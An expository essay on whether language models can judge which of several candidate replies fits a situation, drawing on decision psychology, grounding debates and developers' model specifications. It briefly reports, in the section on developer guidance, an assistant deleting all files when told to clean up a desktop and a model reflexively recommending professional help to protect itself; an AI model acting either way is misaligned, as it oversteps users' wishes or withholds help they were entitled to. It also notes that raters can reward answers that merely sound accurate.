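# Whether language models can judge which of their outputs fit a situation

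## Generating candidate outputs and choosing the one that fits

A language model can write many replies to almost any request that read equally well, but whether it can tell which one suits the situation is a separate question. Suppose a woman tells a group chat that she has just lost her job, and another member asks a model to draft a reply. The model can write a condolence, a tip to read the severance terms before signing anything, a joke about who will fix the coffee machine now, or a question about what happened. If the group is made up of friends who have always joked about their misfortunes, the joke may be the kindest reply and the condolence may seem stiff. If the group is made up of parents who know each other only from their children's school, the joke could upset her.

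The four drafts are candidate outputs, or replies a model could give to the same prompt. Selection means choosing one of them, and it can be done by the model that wrote them, another model or a person. Fit, which some papers call appropriateness, is how well an output suits the goal, people, place and norms of the situation it is meant for. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether language models can judge fit, partly because they disagree about what judging it requires.

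### How one prompt yields several replies

Most language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the "temperature", a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. Suppose that after "I'm so", at a temperature of 1, the model gives "sorry" a probability of 80%, "sad" 15% and "glad" 5%. At a temperature of 0.5, those probabilities become roughly 96%, 3% and under 1%. At 2, they become 59%, 26% and 15%, and odd replies turn up much more often.

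The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already there:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A word sampled early in a reply influences everything after it. A reply that starts with "What" will probably become a question, while one that starts with "Oh" might become a condolence. The same model can give ten different replies when run ten times on the same prompt.

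The context window limits that information. It is the text a model can take into account at once: instructions, earlier messages, any documents, and the reply so far. A fact about the group chat cannot affect the probabilities if it is neither in the window nor in what the model retains from training.

A model's probabilities come from its training. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then usually train it further on comparisons in which people or other models marked one reply as better than another. A high probability therefore means, roughly, that a reply resembles what tends to follow such a prompt or what raters tended to like. That is a decent clue to whether the reply fits in ordinary cases, but a poorer one when the group is unusual.

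Selection can happen during generation or afterwards. It can happen during generation because the probabilities already depend on the context. If the prompt includes the last fifty messages of the chat, and most of them are jokes, a joke becomes more likely. The other three drafts become less likely, even though nothing has compared the four. In selection after generation, the model produces several candidates, and then a person, the same model or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or rank outputs) compares them. Many recent models combine the two, since they write working notes before they answer and may draft a reply there, find fault with it and start again. The comparison is then generated token by token, like the rest of the text.

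Suppose that one in five of a model's candidates fits the situation. Among ten independent samples, the chance that at least one fits is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. A model that chose perfectly would then give a fitting reply 89% of the time, compared with 20% for one that chose at random. In the other 11% of cases no candidate fits, so better judgment cannot help. How far models can improve on random choice is an empirical question, which researchers study as the generation–evaluation gap.

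### How people come up with options and choose among them

People also have to generate options and choose among them. Psychologists who study decisions have mostly supplied the options themselves, but Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* that everyday life rarely offers a fixed list. Someone who misses a train, for example, has to think up ways of passing the time. Kalis and colleagues define an option as the representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. The action need not be feasible, since a person can consider seeing a painting at the Rijksmuseum tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed. They also suspect that some evaluation happens while options are still forming, because people deciding how to spend an evening don't consider buying seven cans of tomatoes and then buying eight.

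*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States on how people narrow thousands of possibilities to a handful of candidates. It distinguishes an action's cached value, which is an average over past occasions (such as "steak is good"), from its context-specific value, which takes the present facts into account (steak would be bad tonight because the guest is vegetarian). Cached values take almost no effort to look up, while context-specific values take thought. The paper proposes that people use cached values to bring a few candidates to mind, then put their effort into judging those few against the situation.

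The two values usually agree, which makes their effects hard to separate, so the first experiment used a situation in which they differ. Participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and that the doctor had told them to avoid foods that have seeds, need much chewing or are moist. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. Immediately afterwards, they listed every dish they had thought of, up to eight, including any they had rejected at once. They then rated each dish from 1 to 7 twice, once for how good it would be under the doctor's restrictions and once for how much they liked it in general. Of 202 recruits, 185 remained after the researchers excluded those who had skipped a rating or had given all their dishes the same one.

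Ratings of general liking and of suitability for the sore mouth were almost uncorrelated (0.07), so their effects could be separated. Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it, while 49% scored above the midpoint for suitability and 33% below it. General liking predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16). But of the dishes people finally chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability and 3% below it, and general liking had no reliable effect on the choice.

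The experiment has three weaknesses. Participants had to remember which dishes they had thought of, and the researchers could only infer how likely a dish was to come to mind, since they had no list of the dishes that never did. Participants also rated the dishes after choosing, so some may have given a higher rating to the one they had already picked. A later series of experiments avoids these last two problems. Morris and colleagues first taught participants, over 132 trials, how many points each month of the year was worth. They then asked for a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and stressed that the points no longer mattered. Months that had been worth more points still came to mind more often, though the effect was small (a coefficient of 0.23, and 0.15 in a preregistered replication). Among the months that came to mind, the points had no detectable influence on which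 one people chose.

Morris and colleagues used a simulation to explain why a mind might work this way even though it brings up irrelevant candidates. Their agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units to use, with examining an action using 1 unit and performing it using 25. An agent that examined every action could perform only the best one, once, while an agent that acted from habit could act 41 times without examining anything. Whenever actions' past values only partly matched their present values, the agents that did best examined between 2 and 12 candidates. With so few candidates, an agent in an unusual situation may never examine the best action.

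The parallel with language models is useful but loose. By definition, a cached value does not depend on the present context, whereas a model's token probabilities change with every word of the prompt. Generation in a model is perhaps closer to another process Morris and colleagues noticed, in which people can partly search their memory for features the situation demands, such as "crispy" and "dry". The parallel still suggests that producing good candidates and choosing well among them can rely on different processes. If so, writing excellent condolences does not show that a model can tell when a condolence is wanted, and that second ability needs its own tests.

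### Three things called grounding

Arguments about models and fit often depend on "grounding", a term researchers use in several senses. One is referential grounding, a link between words and the things in the world they refer to. Someone who has lost a job, or watched a parent lose one, has such a link for the phrase "let go". Whether a system exposed to the phrase only in text has one is disputed.

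Common ground is what the people in a conversation know and know that they share. If all the friends know that the woman hated her job, and each knows that the others know, "congratulations" can be taken as an affectionate joke. If only one of them knows, the same word will shock the rest, even though the facts about her and the job are the same.

The right output also depends on situational information, meaning facts about the present case such as who is asking, where, why, and what has just happened. For example, if someone signed her severance papers this morning, a tip about severance comes too late and will only make her feel worse.

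Pasting the full chat history into the context window gives a model a good deal of situational information and a written record of the common ground, but does not change its referential grounding. The three main views about models and fit differ over which of these matters. On the sceptical view, judging fit takes an involvement in the world that language models do not have, so referential grounding, or something more demanding, matters most. Sceptics would therefore expect the pasted history to improve some replies without fixing the underlying defect. Holders of the learned-from-text view reply that people have written a great deal about situations, including how speakers build common ground and rely on it, and that a model can learn to judge fit from that record. On the missing-information view, models fail mainly because they lack facts about the case or do not ask for them, so the pasted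 history should help a great deal.

### What makes one reply the right one

To test these views, researchers must first decide what counts as choosing well, and they have used quite different standards. Sometimes there is a correct answer, as in the months task above. If the tip about severance gives a legal deadline, for example, anyone can look up whether the date is right.

For the joke, a researcher has no answer to look up, but could show all four replies to the members of the chat and count votes. That makes the group's consensus the standard. A thousand strangers may well prefer the condolence. The result depends on whose consensus the researcher uses, and the same problem arises wherever a group has its own norms.

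Expert preference is another standard, which suits work where most people cannot tell good from very good. A bereavement counsellor might prefer a reply that most people would not choose. But experts also disagree with one another, and their expertise may not extend to these particular friends.

The last standard is success in practice, meaning that the reply did what it was for, such as helping her feel less alone or keep her severance pay. This is probably the standard people care about most, and it is the hardest to apply. The friend sends only one reply, so no one observes what the other three would have done. A fair comparison therefore needs many similar situations and some way of assigning different replies to them. A model can also do well by one standard and badly by another, so a headline claim that models do or do not have good judgment may hold for only some of the standards.

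### What developers ask of their models

The question matters in practice because AI companies now build situational judgment into their published guidance for models. Anthropic released a new "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had earlier trained Claude to follow a list of simple principles, and one of these, choosing the least racist or sexist response, is a rule for selecting among candidate outputs.

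The new document, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, leans away from rules. It grants that rules are predictable and transparent and make a model harder to manipulate into bad behaviour, but argues that they cannot anticipate every situation and do harm when a model applies them rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose. It keeps firm rules chiefly for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. One of its examples would also fit the group chat. A model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs, and carry that trait into other situations.

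Askell and Carlsmith attribute most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge (including knowledge of the context), or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. The missing-information view assumes that the cause is limited knowledge. If models instead lack wisdom, they will still choose badly even when they have all the facts.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the aim as good judgment in situations that the instructions do not explicitly address. The revision adds a subsection on considering context carefully and a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The April 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already discussed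 the risk of misreading a request, with the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

A model can also err by guessing too freely at what a user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns both against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may mention that they could regret it, but the user decides. Mowshowitz finds the principles reasonable but complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This complaint is serious for judging fit, because a model would need help choosing between the joke and the condolence, which are both defensible, whereas almost anyone can see that deleting the files was wrong.

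OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In tests that predate the October revision, OpenAI measured overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures combine results for everything the Spec covers, including tone and approach, so a model could score well and still choose the wrong response for a situation, such as a condolence for friends who wanted a joke.

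## The view that judgment needs a stake in the world

Higher compliance scores would not satisfy the sceptics. They think models lack a stake in how things turn out, and that no specification can supply one. They argue this from accounts of what judgment is, how words come to mean anything, and how a creature tells which facts matter. Some of their arguments, if sound, give a reason to expect models to choose badly. Others show at most that a model's choosing, however good, is not judgment in a full sense. People on both sides often treat these two claims as one.

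### Smith on reckoning and judgment

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made the fullest case for this view in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Smith calls what computers do "reckoning", by which he means manipulating representations, sometimes far better than any person could, without understanding what they are about. He defines judgment as fair-minded deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes his further requirement that judgment be "appropriate to the situation in which it is deployed", so fit is part of his definition.

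Smith requires more than a suitable output. The system must be able to tell an object from its own representation of that object, and it must "defer" to the world when the two disagree. Getting things right must also matter to it. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes his example of a computer instructed to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. A trickster swaps the stick for another just before the copy, and the computer copies the file anyway. The swap might fool a person too, but a person would have had a particular stick in mind and would regard the copy as a mistake. The computer has only the description "what is in the drive", which the new stick also fits.

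Reduced to premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

- To judge a case is to hold one's picture of it answerable to the case itself.
- Only a system to which it matters whether the picture is right can do that.
- Nothing matters to any system that present or proposed AI methods produce.
- So these systems reckon, and do not judge.

Smith does not think more computing power would help. Early symbolic AI was built on the assumption that the world is already divided into neat, nameable objects. Neural networks do better, in his view, because they work below the level of such concepts, using huge numbers of weak correlations. For example, whether an outcrop counts as an island depends on how much detail one looks at, and a network need not settle that in advance. More computing power would give a network a more detailed picture of the world, but it would not give the network a reason to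 care whether that picture is true. Schrier writes in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* that the barrier lies in how algorithms engage with the world.

If the argument is meant to show that models choose badly, it has a gap, because systems to which nothing matters can correct themselves. A program that reads each stick's serial number would catch most swaps. Smith could fairly answer that the engineers who wrote the check were the ones who cared, and he did say that computers represent the world in ways that matter to us and not to them. But he would then have to accept that a system can choose well because its engineers cared. His argument would still apply to swaps that nobody thought to guard against. Mitchell, who believes that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake, emphasizes these cases and holds that AI cannot yet deal reliably with whatever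 falls outside its training. Experiments can check that claim because it is about performance. More precise predictions are hard to extract from Smith. Keer, a sympathetic reader, could not always tell where Smith was describing a specific mechanism and where he was leaving room for a future theory.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's standard is highly idealised. Smith advises people to use a system without genuine intelligence only if they will take responsibility for every inference and every piece of data it relies on. He admits that people often fall short of judgment in his sense, but takes some comfort from the fact that we still notice when they do. Pamuk is not reassured, and argues that before insisting on a human decision-maker, we need to know how often people exercise their capacity for judgment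 well, what happens when they don't, and whether a machine's mistakes would be worse.

Pamuk adds that involvement in the world can distort a decision as well as inform it. A utilitarian, who sees right action as a maximisation problem, might trust good data and a calculator over a person whose involvement has biased them. In the group chat, the member who cares most about the woman may be too upset on her behalf to see that she would welcome a joke.

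Smith himself proposed sorting tasks by the skills they need. In an interview with Brocklehurst, *Brian Cantwell Smith on what alarms him*, he assigned calculating pi to machines and teaching ethics to people. For an X-ray, he would have an AI classify the image and an experienced doctor work out what it means for the patient's life. Pamuk objects that Smith gives no criterion for drawing such lines, and that tasks may start to look like reckoning only after a machine does them well. She suggests that political decisions need judgment and technical ones do not, but this criterion would be little help with a message to a friend. Her objection leaves Smith's account of what judgment is largely unaffected, but it does mean that showing a system cannot judge is not enough to show that a person will choose better, which would require comparing their records.

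### Symbols, an octopus and the world outside the text

Smith wants a system to answer to the world, which it can do only if its words are about the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. A program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and its symbols have meaning only to the people who read them. Harnad concludes that some symbols must be connected to things by something other than more symbols. He suggests that a neural network could learn to pick out horses from sensory input, which would ground the word "horse". The word "zebra" could then be learned through language, as a horse with stripes.

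Harnad aimed this argument at symbolic AI, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also stresses this limit. He denied that neural networks were symbol systems and made them part of his proposed solution, so the argument does not automatically apply to language models. His dictionary example does apply to some extent, because a model that learns only from text has no direct contact with the things words refer to, such as horses. Likewise, *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still treats text as ungrounded.

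Giving a model a camera and an arm would not satisfy every critic either. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) discusses a robot whose aim is successful communication, and objects that the success is not the robot's, because programmers chose the goal and found the settings that reach it. On this view, a system needs its own goals before its words can mean anything to it, which connects the grounding problem to Smith's point about stakes.

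The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, direct the argument at language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions $e$ and communicative intents $i$, the purposes for which speakers use them:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Understanding an utterance means working out the intent $i$ from the expression $e$. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Text contains only the expressions, so a system trained only on text is never given the intents, however much text it is trained on. Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone.

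In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and poses as B. It manages small talk, which is mostly social and only requires coherent replies. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that after similar messages, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

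The catapult reply illustrates selection by resemblance, because it suits the conversation but ignores the request. A system that selects this way could tell that "you have 21 days to sign" resembles what people write about severance, but not whether the woman in the group chat has 21 days. The example also exposes a weakness in this view. If her severance agreement were in the context window, a model could compare the reply with the agreement, which is the same document a lawyer would work from.

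Bender and Koller expected bad answers, and GPT-2, an early language model, gave one when they asked it the bear question in 2019: "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice when asked such questions, which is a problem for the argument. One defence is that the argument applies only to systems trained purely on form. Bender and Koller exempt training that adds something else, such as photographs or records of whether communication succeeded, and developers now train chatbots on people's comparisons of replies. This defence preserves the argument, but it would then no longer apply to most of the models people use.

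The other defence is to deny that good performance requires meaning. Bender and Koller come close to this when they discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. If such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead follow that accurate translation needs no understanding. Anyone who takes that way out keeps the claim about meaning and gives up the prediction about behaviour. (Their opponents, who think text or a model's internal vectors can carry reference after all, reject the claim about meaning too.)

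### Deciding which facts matter

Even a system whose words do refer to things must work out which of those things are relevant to the situation. This difficulty first appeared in a technical form in 1969, when the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. Suppose a robot reasons in formal logic and has a rule that pushing a block changes its position. The rule doesn't imply that the block keeps its colour or that the door stays shut, so the programmer has to add statements for these. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 properties, the programmer might need nearly 100,000 such statements. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

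McCarthy also described a problem that is related to the frame problem but harder to solve. Crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and someone can always think of another condition to add.

Philosophers took from this a more general worry about relevance. In a story Daniel Dennett published in 1984, a robot must rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come out with it. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still deducing that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, sits outside the room identifying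 thousands of things to ignore.

The philosopher John Haugeland gave a linguistic version in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis. To translate "The box was in the pen", one must realise that boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens, so the pen is probably a playpen. A program can store the sizes of all three objects, but it also has to realise that size matters here. If the previous sentence is "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny, and the pen could be a fountain pen after all.

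Sceptics argue from these cases that almost any fact can matter in some situation, so no finite set of rules can determine in advance which ones will. A rule for choosing among the rules would have the same problem. On this view, living things cope because their needs and bodies make some facts stand out before they start reasoning, so a system without needs or a body will fail to pick out what matters.

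The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues trace the ability to judge what fits a situation, which he calls "relevance realisation", to organisms' need to keep themselves alive. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had earlier argued for the body's importance to intelligence. His paper *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior* suggests that detached, logical thought may derive from more involved forms of intelligence and depend on them for guidance. Dreyfus also finds it ironic that computers handled abstract logic brilliantly but struggled with pattern recognition, an ability people share with animals.

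This was a strong argument against the programs of its day. Haugeland called their results on relevance "never better than dismal". But pattern recognition is now the main strength of neural networks, and language models easily resolve sentences like the one about the pen. Instead of searching a list of facts, they use every word in the context at once to compute probabilities, and training has adjusted how much each word counts. The argument left out the possibility that a system without needs could learn what matters from the writing of creatures that have them. Sceptics can still reply that such learning will fail where a fact is too obvious for anyone to write down, as when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

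Needs are not an especially reliable guide either. In the dental-surgery experiment by Morris and colleagues, the dishes that came to mind depended more on what people generally liked than on the sore mouth, and people had to think to rule out the unsuitable ones.

Haugeland also argued that some utterances make sense only to a listener who knows what guilt, shame or embarrassment is like, which bears more directly on the group chat. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* summarises this argument with his remark that computers "don't give a damn". A translator who did not grasp why a story was embarrassing would get the German wrong. By the same reasoning, a joke about losing a job is affectionate or cruel depending on whether it touches something the woman is ashamed of, and a system with no standing to lose might miss that. Bender and Koller expected nearly the opposite. They thought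 a statistical mimic could manage social chat but would fail at practical help, so they would worry about the severance tip rather than the joke.

### Two restatements from December 2025

Later sceptics have had to explain why language models, which they say cannot judge, so often give the answers a good judge would. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) divides judgment into seven stages, from taking in a scene to reaching a verdict, and argues that people and models differ at every one. At the last stage, a person weighs the situation against personal values, cultural norms, reputation and long-term goals, knowing that mistakes can damage relationships or end a livelihood, whereas a model estimates which words are likely to come next. The two processes can produce similar answers, but on this account only the person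 has evaluated anything.

Some of their evidence concerns actual choices. They cite work in which models said that nobody should harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing her for the same purpose. That ordering is hard to defend under any ethical view. Training seems to have attached a prohibition to a topic without any weighing of harms behind it. This is probably the best example in the paper, because the question contained all the relevant facts. But it does not show that the models failed because they lacked a stake, since better training might remove the inconsistency without giving them anything to lose.

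Other examples are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model reading a transcript may take "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral statement, whereas a person would hear the threat in the speaker's voice. This comparison gives the person information that the model lacks. A fair comparison would give both the same transcript, and if the model then did as well as the person, the missing information would explain the original difference.

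The paper also overstates its case in places. It describes a model's judgment as a probability distribution conditioned on context, yet elsewhere calls the same computation "context-agnostic". It says that models entirely lack metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. But *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026), though skeptical of machine judgment, reviews studies in which models could partly estimate what they knew. In one, a researcher inserted the internal representation of a concept into a model and checked whether the model's reports about itself changed. The result suggested some introspection, though it was limited and very unreliable.

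In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues Jia and Tohmé (2025) explain good performance differently. They argue that models rely on the grounding of the people who wrote their training text. Those people had seen snow, handled objects and answered to others for what they said. Their writing has regularities that reflect the world, and a model can use these without any contact with the world itself.

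They put this in mathematical terms. Let $h$ be a person's situation, including what the person knows and wants. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of claims that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set of claims that a reader would take from the model's output. The model succeeds when

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

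Any claim outside the human set counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. In one example, a customer-service chatbot for Klarna, a payments company, correctly answered a programming question, but the supported response was to say that it dealt only with Klarna's services. So the definition covers some failures of fit as well as errors of fact.

The definition also has a consequence for ambiguous requests. Different situations can lead people to type the same prompt $c$. An output that is safe in all of them may contain only what their human sets share:

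$$\bigcap_{h:\,p(h)=c} P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the prompt that situation $h$ produces. Floridi and colleagues have factual claims in mind, but the idea also applies to the group chat. If the joking friends and the school parents send an identical request, the joke is excluded because it suits only one group, and the replies that remain are likely to be bland. Yet a person who received only that request would face the same intersection, so this part of the analysis supports the missing-information view at least as well as the sceptical one.

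Floridi and colleagues' claim about borrowing is more distinctive. They expect models to succeed where people have written plentifully, accurately and consistently about a subject, and to fail elsewhere. They also deny that cameras or robot bodies would help much, because a model receives image files and sensor readings, which are further representations. That description seems to fit any input a machine could receive, though they accept that philosophers still dispute whether a sufficiently rich connection to the world would count as grounding. Pamuk's objection to Smith applies here too, because they again compare models with an idealised human, and real people also say things that reliable sources don't support.

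### Failures the view would predict

Some versions of the sceptical view have testable consequences. If models do not defer to the world, they should carry on with a plan after the facts have changed. A test could mention, forty messages into the chat, that the woman signed her severance papers this morning, and see whether the model still advises her to read them before signing. If models borrow their grounding from the written record, their choices should get worse where that record is thinner, for instance in a small group with unusual customs. If relevance depends on having a body and needs, models should miss requirements that any embodied person would take for granted. And if nothing is at stake for them, their caution should depend more on how a request is worded than on how much harm a mistake would do.

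Such failures would support the sceptics if they met two conditions. First, the model must have the necessary facts, or a lack of information explains the failure just as well. Second, the failure must persist in models with better training. A new model has no more at stake than the old one, so if it stops making a mistake, the absence of a stake did not cause that mistake. People should take the same tests, since they commonly make some of these errors too.

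Other versions predict no failures at all. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room is the classic case. Someone who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching symbols and sends out perfect Chinese replies, and Searle concludes that neither this person nor a computer following the same rules understands the language. As Haugeland told Pagondiotis, this differs from his own point about relevance. Haugeland was explaining why the old programs failed, while Searle held that they would not have understood anything even if they had worked beautifully. (Haugeland thought Searle had missed the target, since nobody had claimed that the part following the rules would understand Chinese. The hope was that the whole system would.)

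Quattrociocchi and colleagues list errors they expect, but their view ends up close to Searle's. They call it "Epistemia" when plausible language replaces evaluation, and they say this condition persists even when a system's answers are accurate. Accurate answers wouldn't be enough to meet Smith's full requirement either, because a system could choose the right reply every time without caring about any of its replies.

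Fenoglio argues most explicitly that judging means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge what one says, demand reasons and impose sanctions. A model's outputs enter that practice, but only people answer for them. Fenoglio says the account is designed so that no behaviour could show that a model holds such a position. The paper leaves open whether some future institution could give an artificial system one, but choosing better replies would not be enough to gain it.

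## The view that text teaches enough about situations

People who hold the learned-from-text view mostly argue that a model can learn from the written record which reply suits which situation, even if it doesn't answer for its replies or care what happens to the woman in the group chat. This is a more modest claim than saying the model has judgment in Fenoglio's sense.

### What kind of understanding this would be

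The question "Does the model understand the situation?" is too vague to test. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues recommend asking whether a particular system S understands a particular target T. In the group chat, T might be what these friends find comforting. S might be a trained model alone, the model with access to the chat history, or the model together with the friend who picks from its drafts. The model and friend together could choose a good draft even if the model could not pick the right one alone.

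Chen and colleagues distinguish two main accounts of understanding. On a model-based account, a system understands something if it has the right internal representations of it. On an ability-based account, it understands if it performs well across a range of cases. Either account can also include requirements about the system's history or conscious experience.

They illustrate the difference with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test cases right. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air friction, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with test scores would prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who cares about internal structure would prefer EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time.

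A social version of LOOK-UP might pair "lost job" with "condolence". It would do well in most chats but badly with the joking friends. The learned-from-text view requires only that a system be able to judge which outputs fit, including in cases that aren't in any table. Internal structure matters mainly as evidence of this ability, since a system that represents what makes a joke welcome should handle more new cases. Smith's demand that the outcome matter to the system would be a further requirement, which a system doesn't need to meet to pick the right draft.

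### How words could have meaning without contact

Bender and Koller would object that a system trained on text cannot know what any of the drafts means. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, answer that this assumes meaning comes from reference. People understand "justice", though there is no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine could exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps usually look like or are made of. If a country made its stamps from clear glass, or sold stamps that exist only online, people would still recognise them as stamps because they are bought to have a letter delivered.

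Piantadosi and Hill conclude from such cases that a concept's meaning lies largely in its role, or how it relates to other concepts. A system has the concept to the extent that its internal states relate to each other in similar ways. People used their concepts to write the text that models learn from, so the text carries traces of the relations between those concepts, and a model trained to predict the text can recover some of them. The octopus lacks part of the concept "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but it has other parts.

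The argument is weakest where it moves from traces in text to relations in the model. Piantadosi and Hill compare this step to working out gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a single changing measurement, but "sometimes" leaves open which relations a model can recover from text. They treat the question as empirical and report encouraging evidence, including a text-trained model that recovered much of how colours relate to one another. Writing in 2022, they also acknowledge that even models trained on images then lacked knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words, which is the knowledge someone would most need in the group chat.

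*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that even if a word's meaning depends on its role in reasoning, that meaning must be grounded in some interaction with the world. One proposal is that models inherit this connection to the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has long used his name. Models trained on that community's writing may refer to him in much the same way.

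*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière, gives a more detailed account, with two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and it must have persisted through evolution, learning or training because carrying the information helped the system succeed. Models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text they train on, just as most people know about quarks only through books and diagrams. For the second condition, the paper relies mainly on the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If developers reward accurate answers, this training preserves states that carry information about how things are.

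The second condition is harder to establish. Raters who cannot check an answer may reward one that only sounds accurate, and training would then preserve states that track what sounds accurate. In the group chat, success would mean that the woman felt better, which no rater was there to see. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise the possibility that models' internal states represent features that don't match human concepts. A model might track something like "what raters approve of after bad news", which would usually match what comforts people but would not among these friends.

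Critics also think the conditions demand too little. One reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and another asked how a model differs from an industrial controller, which engineers also tune until it works. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but thinks the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that they never claimed reference brings understanding or a mind. This defends their account, but it also means a model could refer to severance pay and still mention it at the wrong moment.

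### Why predicting text rewards a picture of the situation

A more direct argument starts from what training rewards. When a model predicts a continuation $y$ of some text $x$, training penalises it by

$$L = -\log_2 P(y \mid x)$$

so the penalty, measured in bits, is large when the model gave the actual continuation a low probability. Suppose that half the chats in the training text are between joking friends, who answer bad news with a joke 90% of the time, and half are between school parents, who do so 10% of the time. A model that cannot tell the groups apart does best by giving a joke a probability of 50% everywhere, at an average cost of 1 bit. A model that can tell them apart pays about 0.47 bits. Training therefore favours whatever internal states help to distinguish the groups, although nobody has labelled them.

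Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring that a model trained to predict words can only predict words. They call this the redescription fallacy, because it treats the goal of training as a full description of what the trained system does. The best evidence that prediction can produce a representation of a situation comes from board games. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research on models trained to predict legal moves, which developed internal states that encode the position on the board and affect the moves they predict. This effect matters because, as Millière and Buckner point out, finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Researchers therefore also alter the internal state and check whether the output changes.

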